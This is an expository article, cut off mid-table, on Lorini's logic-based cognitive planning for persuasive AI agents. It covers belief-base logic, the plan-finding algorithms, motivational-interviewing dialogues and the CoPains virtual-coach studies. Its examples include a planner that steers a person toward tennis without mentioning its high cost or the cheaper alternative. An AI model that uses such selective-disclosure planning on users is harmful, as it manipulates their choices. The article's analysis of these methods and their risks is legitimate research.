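# Cognitive planning: Emiliano Lorini's framework for artificial agents that persuade people

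## What cognitive planning is and what the machine must represent

Cognitive planning is a method for an artificial agent to work out what to say or do to change another agent's beliefs, intentions or behaviour in a chosen way. It belongs to the branch of artificial intelligence that represents knowledge in formal logic. Emiliano Lorini, a researcher at the computer science institute IRIT in Toulouse, developed it with Jorge Fernandez Davila, Dominique Longin and Frédéric Maris.

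*ANR project CoPains* (Lorini, 2019), a kick-off talk for the research project behind the method, explains the idea with an elderly man, Bob, and his companion robot, R2-D2. Bob needs regular exercise, and the robot's goal is to get him to go for a walk. From earlier conversations, the robot has stored that Bob will go out if and only if he is not tired, believes it is sunny and believes it is warmer than 10°C outside. It has also stored that Bob trusts what it says about the weather. Bob has done nothing physical for two days, so the robot concludes that he is not tired. It tells him that it is a great sunny day and suggests a walk. Bob pulls a face. Since he is not tired and now believes it is sunny, the robot infers that the temperature must be the reason for his reluctance. It tells him that he need not worry about feeling cold, because it is above 10°C.

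The robot plans by choosing these two facts, which any weather app could have supplied, from everything it could have told Bob. To choose them, it needs a record of what Bob believes and how those beliefs affect his willingness to walk.

### The CoPains project

Lorini coordinated the CoPains project, short for "Cognitive Planning in Persuasive Multimodal Communication". His entry for the project on the website of the French national research agency (ANR) lists a grant of 544,680 euros and a duration of 36 months from December 2018, but the kick-off slides give 1 February 2019 as the official start.

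The CoPains project applied cognitive planning to health. According to its IRIT home page, *Cognitive Planning in Persuasive Multimodal Communication (CoPains)*, the project aims to build agents that induce people to adopt healthy behaviours and, if necessary, persuade them to change their habits "in their interest". Its examples are taking a prescribed medicine, exercising and eating well. In *Cognitive Planning for Persuasive Multimodal Interaction*, their retrospective on the project, Lorini, Ochs and Sabouret list manipulation among the risks of such a system and say that CoPains did not explore the ethics in detail.

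IRIT was responsible for the planner. Fernandez Davila worked on it with Lorini as supervisor and Maris as co-supervisor. The speech laboratory LPL in Aix-en-Provence was to collect and analyse recordings of people persuading each other, and the computer science laboratory LIS at Aix-Marseille University was to model verbal and nonverbal behaviour. LIMSI, a laboratory in Paris, was to evaluate the finished agent. The company DAVI was to combine the parts in Retorik, its platform for conversational characters, as DAVI (2019) set out at the same meeting. A group from the medical research institute INSERM took part as a subcontractor.

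### From planning about the world to planning about a mind

In classical planning, a program starts from a description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The goal is a condition on the world, such as a box being in another room. In epistemic planning, a goal can also concern what somebody knows or believes. *A Simple Framework for Cognitive Planning (Extended Abstract)* (Fernandez Davila, Longin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that must reveal a secret to one agent while keeping another uninformed. A description of where objects are can't express that goal, so the planner needs a language for stating who knows what.

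*A Simple Framework for Cognitive Planning*, the 2021 conference paper by Fernandez Davila, Longin and colleagues that set out the method, reviews why reasoning in such languages is computationally hard. The first proposals for epistemic planning used dynamic epistemic logic, a very expressive logic of how knowledge changes when agents act or speak. In that logic, whether a plan exists soon becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Later work therefore gave up some expressive power. According to *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021), most search-based planners impose restrictions, such as a limit on how deeply beliefs about beliefs can be nested.

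Cognitive planning widens the goal again, to any cognitive state of the other agent, including intentions. An epistemic planner could have the goal "Bob believes that it is sunny", but "Bob is willing to go for a walk" requires a cognitive planner. The actions can also be nonverbal. Lorini, Ochs and Sabouret describe Ann, who leaves her office door ajar because she knows that her colleague will take this as a sign that she is busy and will not knock.

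Two kinds of goal matter most here. The machine may aim to make a person believe something, or to make her intend or do something. The 2021 paper calls these persuasion on beliefs and persuasion on intentions, and the 2022 abstract calls them persuasion and influence. Both connect the two goals in the same way. People decide based on what they believe, so a speaker can change a person's intentions indirectly by changing the beliefs from which she reasons. The robot cannot make Bob willing directly, so it can only supply beliefs and count on his willingness to follow from them.

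Persuasive and influencing goals are easy to confuse. In *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication*, Lorini (2024) defines a persuasive goal as one aimed at a belief and an influencing goal as one aimed at behaviour. He then illustrates persuasion with a conversational agent, Rob, that tries to get its user, Ann, to stop driving to work. Rob has concluded that Ann cares mainly about money, so it tells her that the car costs much more than the bicycle. By Lorini's definitions, this is influence, because Rob aims to change Ann's behaviour and uses a belief about costs to do so.

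Earlier AI models of persuasion mostly treated it as a matter of argument. Some start from the "persuasion dialogue" of Walton and Krabbe (1995), in which one party tries to persuade another of a view she does not yet hold. Others use abstract argumentation, which leaves out the content of arguments and specifies only which ones attack which others. Some planners even use abstract arguments as their steps. Fernandez Davila and colleagues say their approach differs from these because it represents the beliefs of both parties explicitly and because each step of a plan is an assertion or a question with a definite logical content. In Bob's case, the robot can reason from "Bob is unwilling" to "Bob does not believe that it is above 10°C" only because both are formulas and a third formula connects them.

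The advantage over the probabilistic models in this tradition is less clear. Those models, such as Hunter's from 2015, also represent the persuader's uncertainty about what the other person believes, and they represent it in degrees. The logic of cognitive planning can leave open whether Bob believes something, but it cannot express that he probably does.

Lorini traces the idea of planning one's utterances to work of the late 1970s and 1980s by Cohen, Perrault and Allen, who already treated speech acts (utterances regarded as actions with effects) as steps in a plan. He credits the recent work with new languages and algorithms and a better understanding of how hard the planning problem is.

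### Theory of mind

The robot's record of Bob has two parts, which together make up what psychologists and philosophers call a theory of mind. The first describes Bob's current beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. The second is a model of how these cause one another and lead to behaviour. The rule about the three conditions under which Bob goes out is a small part of this causal model.

Lorini's 2024 paper gives two sources for such rules. The first is weak assumptions of rationality, for instance that a person will not do something if she believes it will have a bad effect and no good one. The second is psychology. According to self-efficacy theory, people are not motivated to take up an activity unless they believe they are capable of it, so a machine using that theory may try to convince someone that she can manage a task. The project's main psychological source was motivational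 interviewing, a counselling method.

In the story, the robot learned Bob's rule from earlier conversations, but the team had not built this ability. The kick-off talk listed learning such dispositions among the challenges, the 2021 paper left it to future work, and Lorini still called it the first challenge in 2024. *Logic-based cognitive planning for conversational agents* (Fernandez Davila, Longin and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine the team built that fills in a person's beliefs and desires during the dialogue. The designer still supplies the general rules about how the person reasons. Lorini acknowledges that a person's attitudes are hard to access unless she reveals them, and that her biases and personality traits are too individual to write down in advance.

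### The belief-base logic

Logicians usually model belief with possible worlds, where an agent believes whatever is true in every world she considers possible. An agent modeled this way believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, however remote, a problem known as logical omniscience. The model also takes the set of worlds as given, so it is little help to someone who has to program a robot and needs to know where that set comes from.

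The logic in Lorini's *In Praise of Belief Bases* (2018) reverses the usual order by starting from the formulas an agent has stored, her belief base, and computing from them which states she considers possible.

A state is a tuple (B₁, …, Bₙ, V), where Bᵢ is agent i's belief base, a set of formulas, and V is the set of atomic facts that are true. The formulas in a belief base can be about beliefs. For example, the robot's base can contain "Bob believes that it is sunny" or "Bob believes that R2-D2 believes that it is sunny".

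Agent i *explicitly* believes α, written △ᵢα, if and only if α is a member of Bᵢ.

Agent i *implicitly* believes α, written □ᵢα, if and only if α is true in every state where all the formulas in her base Bᵢ are true.

Suppose an agent has stored two formulas, "p" and "if p then q". There are four possible combinations of truth values for p and q. The first formula rules out the two in which p is false, and the second rules out the one in which p is true and q is false. In the only remaining case q is true, so the agent implicitly believes q. She does not explicitly believe it, because q is not in her belief base. Explicit belief requires the exact formula to be in the base, so an agent who has stored "p and q" does not thereby explicitly believe "q and p", or even p.

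The logic can also include a common ground, the information that all the agents commonly believe, and it then considers only states consistent with that information. In Lorini's 2018 example, two agents each store p in a private belief base, and "if p then q" is common ground. Both agents therefore implicitly believe q, although neither base contains the conditional.

Lorini proved that the logic has a complete set of axioms and that an algorithm can decide whether any formula is satisfiable. In *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, Lorini (2019) added that, for implicit belief, the same formulas are valid under the new semantics and the standard possible-worlds semantics. The new semantics also gives the designer a list of beliefs that a program can store, inspect and extend, so telling somebody something becomes an operation on that list.

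The base must stay consistent. If it contains a contradiction, no state is compatible with it, so every formula is vacuously true in all compatible states and the agent implicitly believes everything. The 2018 paper adds a condition that excludes such bases. The 2021 planning paper does not, so a machine with contradictory information would conclude that any goal had been reached. Bob's case shows how easily this could happen. After he pulls a face, the robot stores that he is unwilling, which implies that he does not believe it is above 10°C. After the second utterance, the robot must hold that he does believe it. If the robot only adds formulas, its base is now contradictory. It must also remove something, which logicians call belief revision. The 2021 paper covers only additions and leaves revision for later work.

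### One kind of belief for the human, two for the machine

For cognitive planning, the 2021 paper uses only a fragment of the logic, in which the human, h, has an operator for explicit belief and the machine, m, also has one for implicit belief. The reason given is that people have limited time and attention and do not draw every conclusion open to them, whereas the machine is assumed to be capable of computing whatever follows from its belief base. Reasoning in this fragment is also easier than in the full logic, and standard solvers can handle it.

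By itself, the restriction treats people as unable to make even simple inferences. If the machine knows that h has stored "p" and "if p then q", it cannot conclude that she believes q. To reach that conclusion, the machine must either tell her q outright or have a rule from the designer by which she draws that inference.

*A Simple Language for Cognitive Planning* (Lorini and Fernandez Davila, 2019) illustrates such rules with an early version of the framework, in which the human has a set of reasoning schemes that the designer can change for each application. One scheme lets her infer β from "α" and "if α then β". Others concern action. If she believes that not doing something will lead to an outcome she wants to avoid, she comes to believe that not doing it is bad. If she also believes that doing it is not bad, she forms the intention to do it.

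In this example, the goal is again that somebody goes out. He wants to avoid bad health, believes that going out is not bad as long as it is not cold, and considers the machine reliable. The machine's plan is to tell him that it is not cold outside and that his health will be bad if he does not go out. He infers from the first statement that going out is not bad and from the second that staying in would be, so he forms the intention to go out. The authors wrote in every one of these steps.

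By 2021, formulas tailored to the application had replaced the general schemes. In an example about choosing a sport, one of these formulas ensures that a person who believes tennis is moderately dangerous also believes it is not highly dangerous.

This is a sensible way to avoid logical omniscience, but it introduces another idealisation. A person in this model draws every inference for which there is a rule, and no others. Real people miss some of these inferences and draw others without a rule, and they differ from day to day. The 2021 paper also assumes by default that the machine believes the human trusts its judgement and will therefore believe what it says. If Bob nods but privately doubts the thermometer, the robot will still conclude that he believes it is warm.

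## How to state a persuasion problem and compute a plan

In their 2021 paper, Fernandez Davila and colleagues define a cognitive planning problem as a triple ⟨Σ, Op, α_G⟩:

- Σ is the information available to the machine, a finite set of formulas. It includes facts about the world and the machine's model of the human.
- Op is a finite set of operators, the actions from which the machine can build a plan.
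- α_G is the goal, a formula such as "Bob is willing to go for a walk".

Every operator has the form +ₘα, which means that the machine adds the formula α to its own belief base. It may seem odd to describe persuasion as a change in the persuader. But the machine has no access to the human's actual belief base and can plan only with what it believes about her. The paper therefore defines the speech act of informing her that α as

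inform(m, h, α) = +ₘ△ₕα.

When the machine tells the human, h, that it is sunny, it adds "h explicitly believes that it is sunny" to its own belief base. Whether she actually believes it depends on her trust in the machine, and the planning problem includes no test of that trust.

Each operator ε also has an executability precondition P(ε), a condition that must hold before the machine may use it. The paper writes ⟨⟨ε⟩⟩φ for "the machine can perform ε now, and φ holds afterwards". A solution is a sequence of operators ε₁, …, εₖ such that

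Σ ⊨ ⟨⟨ε₁⟩⟩ … ⟨⟨εₖ⟩⟩ □ₘα_G.

In words, the machine's information implies that it can perform the operators in this order and will then implicitly believe it has reached its goal. This guarantees only what the machine will believe, so a correct plan can still fail with a real person. The plan is also a fixed sequence with no branches for different reactions, so if the person objects halfway through, the machine has to plan again.

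### The sport example

The paper's worked example is a machine that helps a person choose a sport after her doctor has recommended regular exercise. There are eight sports, and the machine knows the value of six attributes for each. It also knows that she has four desires:

- She wants a land sport.
- She wants medium intensity.
- She does not want a sport that is only indoors.
- If the sport is expensive, she wants to be able to practise it both alone and in a team ("mixed" sociality).

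The table gives the paper's values and adds a column with the result of checking each sport against the four desires.

| Sport | Environment | Location | Sociality | Cost | Danger | Intensity | Desires it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | water | mixed | single | medium | low | high | land, intensity |
| Running | land | outdoor | single | low | medium | high | intensity |
| Horse riding | land | outdoor | single | high | high | low | intensity, cost condition |
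| Tennis | land | mixed | mixed | high | medium | medium | none |
| Soccer | land | mixed | team | medium | medium | medium | none |
| Yoga | land | mixed | single | medium | low | low | intensity |
| Diving | water | mixed | single | high | high | low | land, intensity, cost condition |
| Squash | land | indoor | mixed | high | medium | medium | location |

A sport is *ideal* for her if it satisfies all her desires. She has a *justification* for choosing it if she has all the information she needs to conclude that it does. The machine's goal is for her to have a potential intention to choose some sport o, which the paper defines as

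potIntend(h, o) = △ₕideal(h, o) ∧ justif(h, o).

She must explicitly believe that the sport is ideal for her and have the facts that justify this belief. Fernandez Davila and colleagues compare this definition to the philosophical account of knowledge as justified true belief.

The machine can tell her the value of an attribute for a sport, or that a sport is ideal for her. It must believe whatever it states, and this is the only precondition for stating a sport's danger level. It may state any other attribute only if she already knows how dangerous the sport is. It may call a sport ideal only if it believes that she already has a justification for choosing it.

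The paper gives this six-step plan as a solution:

1. Tennis is moderately dangerous.
2. Tennis is a land sport.
3. Its intensity is medium.
4. Its location is mixed, indoors and outdoors.
5. Its sociality is mixed, alone and in a team.
6. Tennis is ideal for you.

None of her desires concerns danger, so the machine includes the first statement only because the precondition requires it. The next two statements match her desires for a land sport and medium intensity. For the fourth, the machine uses the rule in Σ that if she believes an attribute has one value, she believes it does not have the others. It infers from "she believes the location is mixed" that she believes tennis is not an indoor sport.

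The fifth statement addresses the conditional desire, which the machine can satisfy by getting her to believe either that the cost is not high or that the sociality is mixed. Tennis is expensive, but its sociality is mixed, so the machine never has to mention the price. The paper notes that if the second half of a conditional desire is true, the machine need not inform her about the first.

She now has all the facts, but in the model she cannot combine them into the belief that tennis is ideal, so the machine has to tell her that too. If the goal were only for her to believe that some sport is ideal, and the last precondition did not require a justification, "Tennis is ideal for you" would be a complete plan, and the machine would not have to explain why.

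Soccer also satisfies all four desires, and its plan also has six steps. The machine would replace the fifth statement with "the cost is medium", because soccer is only a team sport. The planning problem does not rank the two solutions. The paper suggests trying the sports one by one in some order, but gives no principle for choosing the order. Whoever writes the list therefore decides which of the suitable sports she hears about. Tennis comes before soccer in the paper's list, so she hears about tennis and does not learn that soccer, which is cheaper, would also have suited her.

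Having a potential intention to exercise also doesn't mean that a person will exercise. She can be quite sure that tennis is ideal for her and still stay at home because of competing plans, lack of time or fear of failure, none of which are part of the definition.

In this example the machine takes her desires as given and looks for a sport that fits them. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (2024) extends the belief-base approach to changes in preference. In its example, a mother wants her son to tidy his room. She can threaten to forbid television, promise him chocolate crepes, or reassure him that the job will take only a few minutes and need not be tiring. In the model, any two of these speech acts are enough to reverse his preference.

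### How hard the problem is

To check a plan, the machine must decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible state makes it true. Fernandez Davila and colleagues show that this problem is PSPACE-hard for the full belief-base logic. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the input. All known algorithms for the hardest of these problems take exponential time in the worst case.

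The fragment used for planning also rules out implicit beliefs about the machine's own implicit beliefs. The authors prove that satisfiability is then NP-complete, which makes it as hard as SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a propositional formula true. SAT also takes exponential time in the worst case with known algorithms, but there are fast solvers for it that work well on many practical problems. The machine can use one of them if it first translates its question into propositional logic, which takes four steps:

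1. It removes the actions. The rule for the machine's implicit beliefs is [+ₘα]□ₘβ ↔ □ₘ(α → β). To find out whether it would believe β after learning α, the machine checks whether it already believes "if α, then β".
2. It moves every negation inwards as far as possible.
3. It replaces each explicit belief with a propositional variable. "She believes that tennis is a land sport" becomes a single variable that is either true or false. If the explicit belief is the machine's own, the translation adds that its content is true in every state the machine considers possible.
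4. It removes the operator □ₘ by numbering the possible states. One set of variables records which facts are true in which state, and another records which states are possible from which. "The machine implicitly believes β" becomes a long conjunction: β is true in state 0 if that state is possible, and in state 1 if that state is possible, and so on.

The number of states provably never has to exceed the size of the formula, so the result stays reasonably small. The simple model of the human helps in the third step. Because she draws only the inferences the designer has written down, the solver can treat each of her beliefs as a plain variable and never has to work out what follows from them.

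Finding a plan is harder than checking one, but the search only needs to consider plans with at most as many steps as there are operators. Once the machine has added a formula to its base, adding it again changes nothing, so no plan needs to repeat an operator.

Fernandez Davila and colleagues conclude from this that deciding whether a plan exists is in the class Σ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class have the form "is there an x such that, for all y, some easily checked condition holds?" Here x is a plan and y ranges over the states compatible with the machine's information. *An introduction to cognitive planning*, a 2022 tutorial by Fernandez, Longin and colleagues, states the stronger result that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest in the class. Unless Σ₂ᵖ and NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt, no efficient translation can turn the whole search for a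 plan into a single SAT problem. Still, the problem is decidable, unlike planning in full dynamic epistemic logic.

### Trying every plan

*An Implemented System for Cognitive Planning* (Fernandez, Longin and colleagues, 2022) describes the first algorithm the team implemented, which tries every set of one operator, then every set of two, and so on. For each set, the program builds the formula "given Σ, this plan reaches the goal", negates it, translates the result, and passes it to the solver MiniSAT through TouIST, a tool developed in Toulouse for writing logical formulas in a readable way. If the negated formula is unsatisfiable, the plan succeeds in every state compatible with Σ, and the program stops. The preconditions determine the order of the utterances.

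One such check took about 66 milliseconds on average. Fernandez and colleagues describe the computation as polynomial in the number of actions, but that is true only if plan length has a fixed limit. A set of n operators has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and without a limit the program may have to try them all.

The sport example shows how quickly this becomes unmanageable. The six attributes have 17 possible values between them, so eight sports give 136 statements about attributes. Adding the eight statements of the form "this sport is ideal for you" gives 144 operators. The values in the table below are calculated from the papers' figures, not measured.

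| Operators the program may use | Number of operators | Candidates | Time at 66 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements about all sports | 144 | about 11 billion sets of six | about 23 years |
| Only statements that are true in the machine's table, plus "ideal" for each sport | 56 | about 32 million sets of six | about 25 days |
| The same for a single sport | 7 | 126 sets of up to six | about 8 seconds |

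Leaving out the false statements loses no possible plans, because the preconditions forbid them anyway. Taking one sport at a time is also safe in this example. The preconditions and the justification for tennis depend only on statements about tennis, so telling her about yoga can't help. The 2021 paper notes that the full problem has a solution if and only if the smaller problem for at least one sport has a solution. Even if the program had to check all subsets for all eight sports, it would need only about a minute. Taking one option at a time would not work, however, where one fact bears on several options.

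Fernandez and colleagues timed the program on a virtual machine with a Core i7 processor and 8 gigabytes of memory, varying the number of sports and desires. With eight sports, it took 0.070 seconds to find a three-step plan and 4.045 seconds to find a six-step one. With three sports, a six-step plan took 3.274 seconds. If the program had searched all the operators together, it would have had several hundred times as many six-step candidates with eight sports as with three. But the time rose by less than a quarter, so the program almost certainly worked on one sport at a time. It also finished in less than the 8 seconds in the table, which suggests that it did not check every smaller set first.

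### Searching all plans with one formula

The second algorithm encodes all the candidate plans in one quantified Boolean formula (QBF), a propositional formula whose variables are bound by "there exists" or "for all". These quantifiers suit the planning problem, which is to decide whether there exists a plan that works for all compatible states.

In the tutorial, Fernandez and colleagues introduce a selector variable for every pair of operators, which records whether the first comes before the second in the plan. A selector that pairs an operator with itself records whether the plan includes that operator. Some conditions ensure that the selectors describe a proper sequence. For instance, two operators can't each come before the other, and for any two operators in the plan, one must come before the other. The rest of the formula requires each operator's precondition to hold after the operators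 before it are applied, and the goal to hold at the end.

The complete formula is true if some assignment of values to the selectors meets these requirements for all values of the other variables. The program can then read the plan from those selector values. The number of selectors is the square of the number of operators, so seven operators need 49 and all 144 would need 20,736.

The tutorial compares the two methods on plans of four to seven steps:

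| Time in seconds | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.464 | 2.059 | 12.610 | 61.920 |
| QBF | 10.015 | 10.936 | 12.343 | 12.837 |

Each additional step makes brute force four to six times slower. QBF takes about ten seconds even for a short plan, but its running time rises by only 28 per cent from four steps to seven. The two methods take about the same time at six steps. Fernandez and colleagues planned to add a setting that would let the system choose the faster method for each situation.

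For six steps, the brute-force time here is three times the 4.045 seconds in the system paper. The tutorial includes both figures but does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the comparison used more operators. With only the seven operators for a single sport, the only seven-step candidate is the set of all seven, and checking one more candidate could not have added 49 seconds.

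Fernandez Davila and colleagues extended the comparison to plans of up to nine steps in their 2024 journal article. A page from its manuscript, which Lorini included in his slides for an October 2024 talk, plots the times, each averaged over three runs, on a scale of up to 650 seconds and shows a widening gap in favour of QBF. The researchers write that the difference between the methods matters more than the times themselves, and that they did not try to optimise a program meant only as a proof of concept.

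The QBF times are too long for a conversation, since few people will wait ten seconds for each reply. But the search could easily be made faster. The system paper suggests starting the brute-force search with plans that have as many steps as the person has desires. In the sport example it could start at six steps, because every plan needs a statement for each of the four desires, one for the danger level, and the final recommendation. A single sport's seven operators form only seven sets of six, which the program could check in about half a second.

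## How the machine converses, and what tests on people have shown

In the sport example, the machine knows the woman's four desires before it speaks, but with a real person it would usually have to ask. In *Cognitive Planning in Motivational Interviewing* (2022), Lorini, Sabouret and colleagues add questions to the planner and work through a short counselling dialogue about exercise.

### Questions before assertions

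The machine first looks for a plan that consists only of assertions. If there is no such plan, it looks for questions whose answers would make one possible. Each question has the form "Do you think that α is true?" If the human says yes, the machine adds △ₕα to its belief base. If she says no, it adds ¬△ₕα, which means only that she does not believe α. She may believe that α is false or have no opinion. If she also says no when the machine asks about ¬α, she is undecided.

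Lorini and colleagues call this interrogative planning and define two kinds of solution:

- A *strong* plan is a sequence of questions after which the machine can reach its goal by assertions, whatever the human answers.
- A *weak* plan is a sequence of questions after which the machine can reach its goal if she answers yes to all of them.

"Yes" is the default because, according to the paper, someone who asks "Do you think that α?" expects confirmation. With three questions, a strong plan must cover eight combinations of answers and a weak plan only one. Finding a weak plan is in Σ₂ᵖ, the same class as planning with assertions alone. The paper gives no such bound for strong plans.

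The machine in the paper uses weak plans and replans when it gets an unexpected answer. It asks its questions, records the answers and looks again for a plan made up of assertions. It deletes each question from its list after asking it, so it cannot repeat the same questions forever. The conversation ends when the machine has carried out a plan of assertions or can find neither a plan of assertions nor a plan of questions.

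The 2022 paper also separates two speech acts:

assert(m, h, α) = +ₘ△ₕ△ₘα

convince(m, h, α) = +ₘ△ₕα

After asserting α, the machine believes only that the human believes that the machine believes α. She will believe this only if she trusts the machine's sincerity. After convincing her, the machine believes that she believes α herself, which requires her to trust its judgement as well. In the paper, an assertion is worded "I think that α is true" and an act of convincing is worded "α is true". But a person can doubt a flat statement as easily as a hedged one, so the difference in wording does not establish the extra trust. The 2021 paper defines "inform" the same way as "convince", and the counselling dialogue uses only "convince".

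### Revising beliefs after an answer

An answer can contradict what the machine already believes. The 2022 paper therefore divides the machine's belief base into core beliefs, which never change, and mutable beliefs. The machine handles new answers as follows:

1. If the answers contradict the core beliefs, it rejects them and leaves its belief base as it was.
2. Otherwise, it puts the answers and its mutable beliefs together and finds every maximal consistent set, meaning a set that contains all the answers, is consistent with the core and would become inconsistent if any of the remaining beliefs were added.
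3. It keeps only the beliefs that all of these sets share.

In the example of Bob and his companion robot, the robot's core contains the rule about the three conditions under which Bob will go out. The robot's mutable beliefs are that Bob is not tired, believes it is sunny and is unwilling to go. Bob then says he believes it is above 10°C. This is consistent with the core, but not with the core and all three mutable beliefs together, because Bob would then meet all three conditions and be willing to go. The robot can restore consistency by dropping any one of the three mutable beliefs. This gives three maximal sets, each missing a different old belief, so the only belief they all share is the new one.

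The robot now knows that Bob believes it is warm enough, but it no longer has the information that he is rested and believes it is sunny, so it can't conclude that he is willing to go for a walk. Lorini and colleagues write that their procedure guarantees minimal change, but here it deletes three beliefs when deleting one would have been enough, because it has no grounds for choosing among them. A person would see that the robot should drop its belief that Bob is unwilling, since it has just given him a reason to change his mind. The procedure treats every answer as a correction to what the robot believed about Bob, even though the conversation is meant to change Bob's mind.

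When the machine predicts the effect of its own utterances, it still only adds formulas instead of using this procedure, so the problem of contradictory belief bases remains. If Bob has said that he does not believe it is warm, telling him that it is warm would count as a successful plan for any goal, such as getting him to run a marathon.

The fixed core includes the designer's rules about how people reason, so a person can correct what the machine believes about her but not the theory it uses to interpret her.

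### A motivational interview

Motivational interviewing is meant for people who would like to change their behaviour but have not done so. The counsellor asks about their desires and values, and rephrases what they say so that they notice how their behaviour conflicts with those desires and values. She does not lecture them on the benefits of exercise, which most people know. Earlier automated versions followed dialogue trees written in advance. Lorini and colleagues wanted the machine to work out the dialogue itself.

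The machine's goal is that, if the human does not practise a sport, she is aware that this conflicts with her desires. She is aware of the conflict if she desires something, believes she will not get it unless she practises a sport, and believes she does not practise one. The machine's core beliefs include general rules about how she reasons, the assumption that she knows her own desires and habits, and some facts about health. For example, someone with a sedentary life can't be in good health without regular sport, and someone who has an office job and spends a lot of time commuting in traffic has a sedentary life.

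The machine begins by asking whether she practises a sport regularly, and she says no. Asking this is a weak plan because the goal concerns only inactive people, so the machine would already have reached it if she had said yes.

In the next weak plan, the machine asks whether she wishes to be in good health, whether she spends quite some time in traffic every day as a commuter, and whether she has an office job. She says yes to all three, and the machine can now plan two closing statements. The first is that her lifestyle is sedentary, since she commutes and works in an office. The second is that, since her lifestyle is sedentary, she will not satisfy her desire to be in good health unless she practises a sport regularly.

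The order of the statements matters because the machine may make the second only if it believes that she considers her life sedentary. The first statement links her circumstances to that conclusion, and a rule in the core lets her draw it. After the second statement, she believes that her health depends on sport. Since she also wants to be healthy and knows that she does no sport, the machine has reached its goal.

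Under the paper's definitions, the machine could have had a shorter conversation. If it had asked her directly whether her life was sedentary, it would have needed only one closing statement. It could also have left out health and asked whether she wanted to be attractive and to avoid dietary restrictions, because it also stores the fact that nobody can have both without sport. The planner does not rank these conversations, though a counsellor certainly would. No strong plan exists in this example, because the machine has no argument to offer an inactive person who wants none of the things on its list.

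As in motivational interviewing, the machine in this dialogue explores before it tries to persuade, and it appeals to a desire that the person has confirmed. But it asks only yes-or-no questions, whereas a counsellor asks open ones. Lorini, Ochs and Sabouret also say that in motivational interviewing the practitioner avoids premature advice and uses the client's own arguments. In the example, the machine supplies the argument itself after four short answers.

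The 2022 paper leaves two cases to future work. A person may be afraid of getting injured, and a counsellor could reassure her that the fear is unfounded. She may also doubt that she can change, and a counsellor could offer evidence that she can. The paper also leaves implementing the scenario and testing it on people to future work.

### Fears and mixed feelings

The later logic in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* could represent the fear of injury. It defines desires through beliefs about what is good or bad for the agent. If she believes "if I am healthy, that is good for me", she wants health, and if she believes "if I am injured, that is bad for me", she wants to avoid injury. A situation attracts her if it contains at least one thing she wants and repels her if it contains at least one thing she wants to avoid, so the same situation can do both.

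For any fact φ, the logic then looks at all the situations in which φ is true:

| | All of them repel her | Not all of them repel her |
|---|---|---|
| All of them attract her | ambivalent about φ | motivated by φ |
| Not all of them attract her | demotivated by φ | indifferent about φ |

The logic also has a "realistic" version, which counts only situations that she considers possible. Someone who believes that sport will make her healthy but also injure her is realistically ambivalent about sport. The logic has operations for adding and forgetting beliefs. If a counsellor gets her to give up the belief that sport will injure her, she becomes realistically motivated.

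For example, a mother wants her son to tidy his room. At first he is demotivated, because he believes that tidying is tiring and that being tired is bad. The promise of crepes alone makes him ambivalent, so he has no preference either way. If his mother also reassures him that tidying need not be tiring, only the attraction remains and he prefers to tidy.

The logic has no degrees, however, so a small treat and a serious injury cancel out just as two small things would. The team's program is a model checker, which tests whether a given statement about the agents' attitudes is true. It covers only the part of the logic without belief change. It checked a version with 60 children in 5.67 seconds, but does not choose what to say to them.

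### The virtual coach

The CoPains project tested a motivational interview on people. For *A virtual coach with more or less empathy* (2023), Chauvin, Clavel and colleagues recruited 48 French adults aged 50 or over who felt they were not active enough. They randomly assigned 16 to each of three versions of a session about exercise. Two versions used Jean, an animated coach who looks like an athletic man of 60. The empathic Jean summarised what people said, asked their permission before moving on and looked sorry when they expressed fear. The directed Jean offered them only positively worded answers, smiled more broadly and gave them no way to leave early. The third version was a website with the same information.

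Both Jeans followed a dialogue tree, the technique that cognitive planning was supposed to replace, rather than using the logical planner. The tree had 81 statements, and people chose one of two to five replies at each of about 20 turns.

Participants filled in questionnaires before the session, then one week and four weeks after it. The table shows the average changes. Barrier self-efficacy is a person's confidence, rated from 0 to 10, that she can overcome obstacles to exercise. Intrinsic motivation is scored from 1 to 7. A MET-minute is a minute of activity weighted by how much energy it takes.

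| Average change | Empathic coach | Directed coach | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier self-efficacy | +0.65 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Intrinsic motivation | +0.38 | +0.02 | −0.16 |
| Weekly activity (MET-minutes) | +1,034 | +874 | +853 |

The empathic coach came out ahead on all three measures, but none of its advantages over the directed coach was statistically significant. People did not find it significantly more trustworthy or empathic either. According to the abstract, the empathic coach significantly raised self-efficacy. Self-efficacy did rise significantly within that coach's group, but this does not show that empathy caused the rise. The only significant difference between groups was in intrinsic motivation, between the empathic coach and the website, and with so many comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

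Activity rose significantly across the whole sample, by a median of 360 MET-minutes a week. But no group went without a session, so joining a study about exercise and filling in its questionnaires may have been enough to cause the rise. Participants also estimated their own activity, and some found the questionnaire hard to fill in. A week after the session, 24 of 44 respondents had planned a new activity, but only eight reported a month later that they had started it. The planner's definition of a potential intention doesn't account for this gap between intending and doing.

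### The persuasive face

Cherni, Bertrand and Ochs (2024) worked on the coach's head movements and facial expressions in *Be Persuasive! Automatic Transformation of Virtual Agent's Head and Facial Behavior*. They trained classifiers on 1,000 video film reviews that viewers had rated for persuasiveness, and computed typical patterns of both from the persuasive clips. Their tool, THRUST, takes a video of someone speaking neutrally, blends the person's movements with these patterns and plays the result on an animated character.

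To test it, they filmed four people saying two sentences each and made three versions of every clip. One copied the speaker's movements, one transformed them and one added random noise. They included the noisy version to check whether viewers simply prefer a face that moves more. Online, 89 people watched the clips without sound and rated how persuasive the character was from 1 to 5. The transformed version averaged 2.43, the copy 2.18 and the noisy one 1.93. The differences are significant, but even the best score is below 3, the middle of the scale.

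The average also hides a large difference between the two sentences:

| Perceived persuasiveness | Copied movements | Transformed movements |
|---|---|---|
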